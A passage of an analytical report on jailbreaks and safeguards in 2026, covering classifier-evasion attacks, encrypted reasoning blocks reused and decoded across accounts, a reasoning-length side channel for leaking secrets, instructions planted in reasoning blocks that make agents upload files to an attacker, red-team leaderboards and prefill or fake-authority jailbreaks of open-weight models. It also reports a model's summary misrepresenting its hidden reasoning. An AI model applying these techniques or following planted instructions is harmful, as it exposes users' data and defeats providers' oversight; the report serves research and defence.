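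These results do not apply directly to Anthropic's classifiers, which were not among the 12. Three of the four detectors were small models, and the attacking program had access to each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. A commercial service would normally reveal much less.

Nasr and colleagues also set out to learn whether a defence could fail, and deliberately ignored how many resources an attack would take. In their view, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of processors. Anthropic and OpenAI have a more modest goal, which is to make finding a universal jailbreak take a lot of time and resources, so a defence can meet their goal even if Nasr and colleagues would consider it insecure.

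The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested two of the strongest commercial systems with an automated attack whose only feedback was whether each request was blocked. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its reward programme.

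The scores in the table measure how much of the expected technical detail the answers contained, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The attack had not used these biological questions during its search. Without the attack, the score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0%.

| Defence | Average score | Best of 50 attempts | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 queries, about $330 |
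| Constitutional Classifiers, with better prompting of the model | 68% | 80.4% | as above |
| GPT-5 input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 queries, about $210 |

The attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, AISI used a basic human-written jailbreak, and found such jailbreaks much easier to develop.

Hiding the reasoning made no difference here because the attack didn't use it. When a filter blocks a request, the attacker learns that it was blocked, and AISI showed that this information can be enough for an attack to succeed.

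The $330 covers only the final search. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld parts of the method and the attack strings. It describes its target as the system that had withstood the 3,700-hour public challenge and does not mention testing the 2026 version, which uses probes.

### Watching for the search

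Both developers reply that a classifier works alongside other safeguards. An attack that needs hundreds of thousands of attempts is easy to notice, and AISI had used accounts that were exempt from bans. AISI acknowledges that repeated flags on a standard account would probably get it closed. Anthropic had made the same argument after its public challenge, where it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

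AISI largely agrees. It thinks better classifiers may do little against this kind of attack and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed countermeasures to the attack, but neither the details nor test results are public.

Account bans could make this search much harder. In a hypothetical case where half of the 660,000 queries set off the classifier and the provider closed each account after 20 flags, the attacker would have needed 16,500 accounts. The queries would still cost about $330, but buying or creating the accounts would cost far more, and thousands of new accounts sending similar text would look suspicious.

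For Astra, OpenAI can respond short of a ban by monitoring an account more closely, making the model refuse a wider range of requests, or removing access to advanced biology and cybersecurity help. Its monitors also use more context for users it considers high-risk. That should help with the mosaic problem, in which a user collects harmless-looking pieces of information in separate conversations. OpenAI's list of threats includes people who combine permitted steps across sessions and accounts.

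OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will flag some honest users who are defending computer systems. It offers these users a separate route to wider access if they verify their identity.

Bans and pattern detection work best while someone is still searching for a jailbreak, because the provider can count the attempts that set off the classifier. Once a universal jailbreak exists, someone else can use it from a new account and may never set off the classifier. The provider then has to recognise the jailbreak itself or detect harmful content in the answers.

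## May to August 2026: hidden reasoning recovered from encrypted blocks

Classifiers and account bans control what users can send to a model and the answers they get back, but hidden reasoning also leaves the provider's servers in encrypted copies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send to developers' software. In May 2026, an outsider showed that these copies worked in conversations other than the ones they came from. By July, other researchers could read the reasoning in them.

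### Why providers send the reasoning out

A language model keeps no memory between requests. When a program sends the second message of a conversation, the provider has to look up the first in its own storage or have the program send it again. Many programs send it again, sometimes because the customer does not let the provider keep any data.

An agent that pauses to run a tool also needs its earlier reasoning when the result comes back. Otherwise it has to work out again what it was doing. The provider therefore gives the program an encrypted reasoning block to hold, instead of storing the reasoning for every conversation itself.

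Providers have not published how they encrypt the blocks. The cryptographer Matthew Green (not the Green who led *Leaky Thoughts*) examined some in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and concluded that providers probably use authenticated encryption. In this method, a cipher turns the text into something that looks random to anyone without the key. The provider also uses a key to compute an authentication tag, a short value that no longer matches if anyone alters the block. The user's software holds the block and later sends it back, and the provider rejects it if the tag is wrong.

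A valid tag proves that the provider made the block, but it doesn't prove that the block belongs to this customer or conversation unless the provider included those details when it computed the tag. Cryptographers call such details associated data.

Imagine the bookshop assistant cannot keep its notes between visits. At the end of each visit it writes down its thoughts about the murder mystery, seals them in an envelope and gives it to the customer to bring back. She can't read the notes without breaking the seal. But the envelope has no name or date on it, so she can give it to a friend or take it to another branch, where the staff will accept it because the seal is unbroken.

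### Blocks that worked in any conversation

Matthew Green got an error whenever he altered an encrypted block, but not when he sent back an unaltered block in the wrong place. Old blocks worked out of order, in new conversations and in other people's accounts. OpenAI's blocks also worked across different models, though he had more trouble with Claude. He inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

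A model could accept a block without using its contents, and most of the time Green saw no effect. In one test, though, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account. Green then sent the block containing that reasoning to a new conversation in another account, and the answer included the number, although he hadn't asked for it.

He could not turn this into a reliable way of extracting secrets. If he had told the first model to keep the information from the user, the model that received the block mostly followed that instruction too. He still suspected that a way existed, and he published partly so that others could look for it.

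### A secret revealed by length

Matthew Green also found that longer reasoning makes a longer block. Nobody outside the company can read a block, but anyone who holds one can see its length without reusing it.

He put a secret number between 0 and 255 in a model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. A number in this range can be written as eight bits, each 0 or 1. He then asked the model to reason about one bit at a time, doing a short calculation if the bit was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible reply was the same either way, but the length of the reasoning revealed the number.

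The number was 163, which is 10100011 in binary. Green ran ten trials for each bit, 80 in total, and sorted the bits by whether the reasoning was long or short.

Repeating the trials makes the method much more reliable, because the length of a model's reasoning varies between attempts. Suppose a single trial gives the wrong bit 10% of the time. With one trial per bit, the chance of getting all eight bits right is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If a majority of at least six out of ten trials decides each bit, the chance rises to about 99%.

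Better encryption would not prevent this leak, because the model does a different amount of work depending on the secret. A provider could pad every block to the same size, but the number of reasoning tokens it reports charging for would still reveal the difference. Green got a similar result just by timing the replies, which a person can do in an ordinary chat window without seeing a block. To hide the time as well, the provider would have to delay quick replies to take as long as slow ones.

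The leak is slow, which limits its use for jailbreaks. An attacker could extract a short password, but 3,000 characters of instructions for making a toxin would take 240,000 requests, at eight bits per character and ten requests per bit. The model would also have to work out the instructions in its reasoning instead of refusing. Green hoped to extract the companies' own secret instructions this way, but failed because models reached through the developer interface had no such instructions and made some up.

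Green reported both findings. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in either finding, but might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this was a fine decision, but he advised both companies to stop blocks from working across conversations and accounts before anyone found a harmful use for them, and events over the next two months proved that advice right.

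### Reasoning recovered through weaker models

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by passing the encrypted blocks to weaker models from the same provider and getting them to write out the contents. The companies had trained their best models thoroughly to keep their reasoning private, but had often trained the cheaper ones less thoroughly. The secrecy of a strong model's reasoning therefore depended on the weakest model that would accept its blocks.

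In early July 2026, the other Claude models in the test accepted one another's blocks but none from Claude Fable 5. Panfilov and colleagues do not explain why. Anthropic may have tied Fable 5's blocks to that model. If so, at least part of the remedy was already practical before the researchers reported the flaw.

Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare with the recovered reasoning, so they compared lengths. They had each model solve 120 programming problems, then compared the number of tokens in the recovered reasoning with the number the provider reported. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, according to a blog post by team member Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. They were also about five times as long as the summaries that users normally see.

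A matching length doesn't prove that the recovered text is an exact copy, since a paraphrase could be equally long, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token. But a model inventing the text would be unlikely to match the length so often.

Some of the recovered reasoning also differed from the official summary. For one competition problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a patient attempt to work out the geometry. In the recovered text, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before trying to derive it. Some of GPT-5's reasoning was in a shorthand that is hard for a person to follow, which may make it harder to monitor.

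### Secrets in public logs

Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents so that others can learn from them or reproduce the work. These records may include encrypted reasoning blocks that the programmers cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 blocks.

A language model then searched the text and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service). Many of the personal details came from benchmarks that give an agent an invented person to work for. The private information from real user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

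Only 0.3% of blocks contained anything private, but 328 sessions (4.9%) had at least one such block, with an average of about three each. A common cause was users asking the agent to remove secrets from a session before they published it. The agent would list the secrets in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to delete, so the block still held the full list after the agent had removed them from the visible text.

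The researchers recovered 704 private items from the genuine sessions. Of these, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, perhaps because the user had deleted them or the model had drawn them from its memory of the user. The other 640 did appear there. If the decoding model received only the blocks, as the researchers' description suggests, these matches are better evidence of accuracy than the token counts, because a model is very unlikely to guess a stranger's password.

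This was a serious privacy breach rather than a jailbreak. Unlike the victims of most of the attacks described so far, those affected were users who could not check what they were publishing because the reasoning was hidden.

### How far this amounts to a jailbreak

Panfilov and colleagues present jailbreaking as one of four uses for the flaw. Providers avoid training the chain of thought to follow their policies, so it can contain material that the model has learned to leave out of its answers. Anyone who recovers the reasoning also gets that material.

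The evidence is a single example about car theft. The researchers reworded a HarmBench request so that Claude Opus 4.8 would think about the subject at length but give only advice for car makers. The answer recommended better security features, but the recovered reasoning named makes that are easy to steal and listed several weaknesses that thieves exploit.

We can't tell from one example how often this works or on which subjects, and Panfilov and colleagues give no success rate. They also don't report whether Opus 4.8 would have refused the original request. In its reasoning, the model classed the reworded version as a legitimate security question and described some of the weaknesses as notorious. Even in its visible answer, it described the lack of an engine immobiliser as a glaring weakness. The hidden text would have helped a thief, but probably not much.

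Car theft is also far from the subjects Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on, so the example did not test whether someone could recover instructions for a toxin while those classifiers were running. An input filter might block such a request before the model reasoned about it. Anthropic has not specified whether its classifiers or probes cover the hidden reasoning, but if they do, they might stop the model partway through.

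The example does show that an output filter can pass an answer when the reasoning behind it contains content the model withheld from the answer. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning anyone could read. The new result extends it to a commercial model whose developer relied on keeping the reasoning hidden.

A better test would send a model requests on dangerous subjects that it normally refuses, with all the production safeguards on, and measure how often the recovered reasoning gave real help. This might be rare, because Li and colleagues found that reasoning was only slightly more harmful than answers on average, and a model that recognises a dangerous request immediately may write very little about it. The providers can still run this test, since they can read the reasoning without recovering it from an encrypted block.

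Recovered reasoning might help an attacker indirectly. It would show why a model had refused, which is feedback that hiding the reasoning is meant to withhold. It would also provide samples of the model's style, and CoT Forgery had needed only a few of those to write convincing false reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues tested neither use. Anyone who collected samples while the flaw was open would still have them after it was fixed.

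### Instructions planted in a block

The flaw also allowed a form of prompt injection. An attacker could get a model to reason about a malicious instruction, save the encrypted block containing that reasoning, and place it in a shared session. A victim who continued the session would send the block to the provider without being able to read it, and the model would treat the contents as its own earlier reasoning.

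Panfilov and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a block of this kind along with an ordinary request for a script that would add a slide to a presentation. The model wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. In a longer test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a research task from a poisoned session and uploaded a log of its methods every time it changed the file.

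Ye and colleagues had shown that false reasoning in a user's message easily misleads models. Here the reasoning was genuine and arrived in the place reserved for it, so the model had even less basis for rejecting it. The demonstrations did not include success rates. The planted instruction was hidden, but anyone who read the script carefully could see the upload, and a monitor that checks an agent's actions would have had a chance to catch it.

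### Exploitation and repair

Someone else was already using the weakness to extract protected reasoning from OpenAI's models. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the operation, which began in early July. Its apparent purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

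Those figures come to about four prompts per user over the two days. If the prompts were evenly spread, a rule that closes an account after 20 suspicious requests would have caught very few of these users. OpenAI needed to spot the pattern across accounts. It linked a core part of the activity to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI but, as Johnson pointed out, published no technical evidence for this.

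OpenAI wrote that the operators "did not break our encryption". This is accurate, but the company decrypted the blocks for anyone who sent them back, in any conversation.

Distillation matters for jailbreaks because whoever trains the copy decides what it will refuse, so an attacker who controls a capable copy does not need to get past the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes this argument, and the company adds that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. That figure measures volume, not how hard it would be for one person to recover one piece of reasoning.

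All three providers acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer carry out their attacks. Writing for Snyk, Beurer-Kellner attributes this largely to tighter checks on blocks, such as adding information about the conversation so that a block works only in that conversation and with the model that produced it.

### Comparing the remedies

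The most direct remedy is to keep the reasoning on the provider's servers and send the user's software a random identifier, which the provider would use to look the reasoning up. The identifier contains nothing to decrypt, but the provider would still have to check that it came from the right account and conversation, or people could reuse identifiers as they had reused blocks. Storing the reasoning costs money and makes the service more complicated. It also doesn't suit customers who forbid the provider to keep their data, and serving those customers is among the main reasons encrypted blocks exist.

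Binding keeps the blocks but ties them to their context. The simplest version adds the customer's account number to the associated data, so that a block taken from a stranger's public log fails the check. Panfilov and colleagues propose going further and giving each block a label computed from the one before it:

label_(*n*+1) = H(user, conversation, H(reasoning_*n*, salt₂), salt₁).

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes. The salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. The label on the third block of a conversation therefore depends on the reasoning in the second. If somebody moves the third block to a new conversation, the provider computes a different label and rejects the block.

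Binding each block to the whole conversation would make the remaining blocks useless whenever a user changed the conversation, and users have good reasons to do so. They may go back and try a different question, switch to a cheaper model, or let the software shorten a long history, which developers call compaction. The lighter version allows these changes but gives less protection, because an attacker could still send back a complete conversation in its original order.

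A new label cannot protect blocks that are already public, so the provider has to retire the old key and refuse everything encrypted with it. That also affects honest customers who want to resume an old task, so the researchers suggest letting them exchange their blocks for new ones after proving that they own the session.

Even with perfect binding, a user may be able to persuade the same model, in the same conversation, to repeat its earlier reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" and recommend training models to refuse such requests as well. A provider could also delete the reasoning after each reply, as some already allow, but the model would then lose whatever it had worked out.

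Matthew Green made the remaining proposal, that models may have to check their policies before they reason about a request at all. It is the only one of these remedies that addresses the length leak, since a model that never reasons about the secret can't leak it through timing. It would also keep harmful material out of the reasoning. But applying a policy often takes reasoning, as Green recognised, and deliberative alignment improved refusals by letting the model think about the rules first. A quick check would probably also have let the car-theft request through, because it looked like a question about security.

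| Remedy | Reuse in another conversation | Model persuaded to repeat its own reasoning | Length leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage on the provider's servers | Prevented, with access checks | Still possible | Still possible |
| Binding blocks to their context | Mostly prevented | Still possible | Still possible |
| Deleting reasoning after each reply | Prevented | Prevented for earlier replies | Still possible |
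| Policy check before reasoning | Still possible | Less to repeat | Prevented if the check catches the request |

Later events suggest binding was necessary but not enough. In October 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found another way to extract raw reasoning from OpenAI's models, through compaction. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that compaction would be awkward to combine with strict binding.

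In November, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026), a report on its defences. O’Shei (2026) summarises the main changes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI now ties reasoning to the messages before it and drops the reasoning if anyone edits them. It also checks whether a model has copied its reasoning into the instructions it sends to tools. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

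The improvement is large, but the starting rate is striking because Astra came out in September, after the August repairs. Attacks also still sometimes succeed. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.2% chance of success, someone who made 500 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That attacker might get only one piece of reasoning, which would be of little use for training a model but could be harmful if it contained a password or a missing step in a dangerous procedure.

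O'Shei repeats Willison's complaint that developers pay for reasoning they cannot read, and adds that they often need to read it to notice an agent going wrong before it does something destructive. Panfilov and colleagues accept that concealment lets a model think about harmful material without passing it on, but it also let private data and planted instructions travel unseen. They suggest that providers consider revealing the reasoning of older models so that more people can study it.

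### Reconstruction from answers and summaries

Some attackers can use a good imitation of the hidden reasoning instead of the real thing. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and collected its answers and reasoning summaries. They trained a separate model to write long reasoning that could have led to each answer, then trained a small open-weight model on this invented reasoning. The small model scored 76.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone.

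Companies seem to have tried something similar. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

None of the changes to encrypted blocks would stop this, because the attacker never uses one. Providers could make it harder by shortening or removing the summaries, but honest users would then see even less of the reasoning. For someone who wants harmful content, a reconstruction is also much less useful than the original reasoning. The reconstructing model can fill in the steps of an algebra problem because it can do algebra. If the real reasoning contained a password, or a chemistry detail that neither the answer nor the summary hinted at, the model could only guess.

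## December 2025 to December 2026: what red teams found in current systems

Most outside testers see no more of a model's hidden reasoning than an ordinary customer does. They send prompts to a commercial service, read the answers and count the harmful ones, so their results show how well the whole system, including its filters, resists jailbreaks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

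The effort needed to jailbreak leading systems had risen sharply in one subject, biological misuse. AISI compared how two systems released six months apart handled requests for help with it. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. AISI does not name the systems, and it also found large gaps between systems released at about the same time. If the two came from different companies, part of the difference may therefore reflect how much each company spent on safeguards. In May 2026, the New York Times reported that AISI had broken what was then OpenAI's newest model in about six hours.

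Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. Some extra filters cover only one subject, and AISI suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend without annoying honest users. Coverage was inconsistent even within a subject, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

AISI's timings depend on the skill of a few experts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran a more systematic comparison in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. Twenty-three of them carry the harmful request, for instance inside a role play or an unfinished document. The other 44 add something to it, such as a claim of authority, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message.

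The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations, along with 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose by hand. They tested each on five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, they dropped weak combinations early:

1. Each combination faced 8 harmful requests per subject and went on if it worked on at least 4.
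2. It then faced 24 new requests and had to work on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests for that subject. A combination that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

Half of the requests stated a harmful aim openly. The other half asked for technical details with few innocent uses, and outside specialists reviewed this second half. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. Each answer had to pass on all three.

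The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one subject. The last column is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Chosen by an expert (500 tried) | Average cost per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
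| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one subject, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more efficiently. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the stronger results were not limited to the two companies' newest models.

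FAR.AI based a "Minimal Standard" on these tests. To meet it, a model must reliably resist known jailbreaks of these kinds, and others that are easy to find, using defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it. Timm and colleagues stress that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, because the standard leaves out whole classes of attack.

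FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so the weakest capable model matters most. The post says $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject. The paper's results don't support that, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Why finding nothing proves little

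If a share *p* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for a model, the chance that 1,000 random tries all miss them is (1 − *p*)^1000. With *p* at 0.3%, that is about 5%, so after 1,000 failures we can be roughly 95% confident that the share is no higher than 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the random search could have found nothing against Claude Fable 5 even if hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks existed among the combinations it drew from.

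Timm and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for the unbroken models would cost an attacker more than $14,200, if such a jailbreak exists. That figure is best read as the average cost when the success rate per try is at the 0.3% limit, which means about 333 tries. A lucky attacker could pay much less, since about one in four would succeed within the first 100 tries at that rate.

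The estimate also depends on the attacker using this search method. Timm and colleagues excluded all attacks that change their prompts in response to the target, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. AISI's Boundary Point attack works that way, and each final search cost only a few hundred dollars once AISI had developed the method. We therefore can't infer from FAR.AI's figure what a good adaptive attack on Fable 5 would cost.

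The automated judge made the test harder to pass than it sounds. Compared with human reviewers, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers as jailbreaks. If those rates applied evenly, a combination that actually worked on 75% of requests would appear to work on about 58% and fail. It would need to work on about 98% to pass.

The judge missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology, so even a jailbreak that always worked might have seemed to work only 67% of the time. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's errors may have made the defences in biology look stronger than they were.

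That probably doesn't explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI. Human reviewers read 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after rechecking disputed cases. The reviewers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers from Grok and Gemini were correct.

### Which requests the providers blocked

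Timm and colleagues also sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the provider rejected it before the model wrote anything. Anthropic blocked every attempt on Claude Fable 5 in all five subjects. The next table gives the figures for the other three models, averaged over the two kinds of request.

It also shows a second cost estimate for the two weaker models. This estimate assumes an attacker who tests combinations one at a time, checks the promising ones thoroughly and stops at the first that works. It differs from the averages in the previous table because it accounts for many successful jailbreaks being near-copies of each other.

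| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 90% | 99% | none found | 82% | none found |
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

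All the providers blocked most biology requests, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in biology. Google blocked almost nothing in the other four subjects, and red teams jailbroke Gemini in all of them. This is fairly good evidence that a filter in front of the model helps prevent jailbreaks. The Grok results fit too. Red teams found ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other subjects stayed about the same or rose, as one would expect if xAI had strengthened only its biology defences.

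Blocking requests in advance doesn't explain two of the results. Grok's provider blocked 39% of chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the subject in which Grok was easiest to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks in chemistry although OpenAI blocked only 1% of requests in advance. Something else must have protected Sol, perhaps its refusal training or the activation classifiers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, which can stop a reply after it has begun. FAR.AI's count leaves out such stops because it covers only blocks that come before the model starts to write.

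The figures also cover only plain requests, and a filter that stops all of those may still let a disguised one through. Most of the 67 building blocks are for disguising requests. Fable 5's perfect score on the plain requests doesn't measure the model's own refusals or reasoning, because those requests never reached the model.

### The June jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken a month before FAR.AI tested it. According to the security company F5 (2026), Amazon researchers used the model to find a few known software flaws, and once got it to write code demonstrating an attack on one. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US Commerce Department suspended access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone.

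Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model has similar weaknesses. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the model returned worldwide on 1 July with the jailbreak addressed. Anthropic had added a classifier that recognises requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploits and sends them to Claude Opus 4.8. F5 reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of Anthropic's tests but also catches some legitimate programming requests.

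FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, when this classifier was already in place. The test's 75% threshold would have excluded a narrow jailbreak anyway, even though a hacker may need only one working exploit.

### Open-weight models

The companies behind these four models can repair their defences after an attack, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

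Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026. The model refused every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three kinds of attack then succeeded almost every time:

| Weakness exploited | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes it is in an unrestricted test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
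| The model accepts a false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message |
| The model continues an answer that the attacker has begun | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the answer |

The third attack exploits prefill, a feature that lets a developer write the opening of the model's answer. Zou and colleagues' suffixes had to make the model produce an opening that agreed to the request, but an attacker with prefill can write that opening directly.

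The first attack broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an ordinary message and no prefill. It reused, without changes, a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have filtered them. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

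Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer for it with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. AISI has argued that strong safeguards on the best models give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread. In late 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If a model that anyone can download matches the closed models, safeguards on the closed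 models give society much less time to prepare.

Moonshot has, however, tried to separate general ability from the ability to do harm. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities before releasing the weights. A jailbreak can make a model comply with harmful requests, but it can't give the model skills it lacks. FAR.AI's 99.4% is the rate at which the model gave harmful help, so it is a poor measure of how well the jailbroken model could hack.

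The British and American governments' AI institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, in an evaluation published by the US standards agency NIST. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, so its limited skill was more of a protection than its refusals.

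### How much the rankings agree

Other tests only partly confirm FAR.AI's order. In its security index for August 2026, F5 (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, as FAR.AI's results would suggest. The order is different in a live ranking by the security company 0DIN, whose known exploits worked on GPT-5.4 in 36% of attempts, on Grok 4.20 in 34% and on Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18%. 0DIN tested different versions from FAR.AI, so the two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, but knowing which company made a model is not a reliable way to predict how it will do on a given set of prompts.

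Published benchmarks can greatly overstate how well a model resists jailbreaks. The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance, using a public set of prompts from two attacks invented in 2023. Struppek and colleagues jailbroke the same model on nearly every request. Both results can be true, because a model that resists the older prompts may still be vulnerable to an attack posted on social media last year.

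Attack success also depends on the length of the conversation. Cisco (2026) tested models with single messages and with longer exchanges, and the two success rates for Gemini 3 Pro differed by 55 percentage points. Some models did better in long conversations and others did worse. FAR.AI sent one message and at most a fixed follow-up, so its ranking could change under attacks like Crescendo, which develop over several turns.

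Many of these tests also reward a model for refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that addresses this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. A model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives the first more weight. One of the index's five tests uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out the ambiguous cases where Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped least.

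Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This setup realistically reflects what an attacker would face, but it also means that a gap between a closed and an open model on the index could come from the models, the filters or both.

### Does hidden reasoning predict robustness?

The table below lists the systems FAR.AI tested. For the first four, the counts are for the random search, then for the expert's combinations.

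| System | Can users read the reasoning? | Outer defences | Tester's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No, at most a summary | Classifiers, which blocked every plain request | Developer interface, fixed prompts | 0 and 0 universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No, at most a summary | Misuse monitors and activation classifiers; most biology and cyber requests blocked | Same | 0 and 0 |
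| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No, normally a summary | Nearly all biology requests blocked, almost nothing else | Same | 18 and 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | Not reported | Most biology and some chemistry requests blocked | Same | 63 and 385 |
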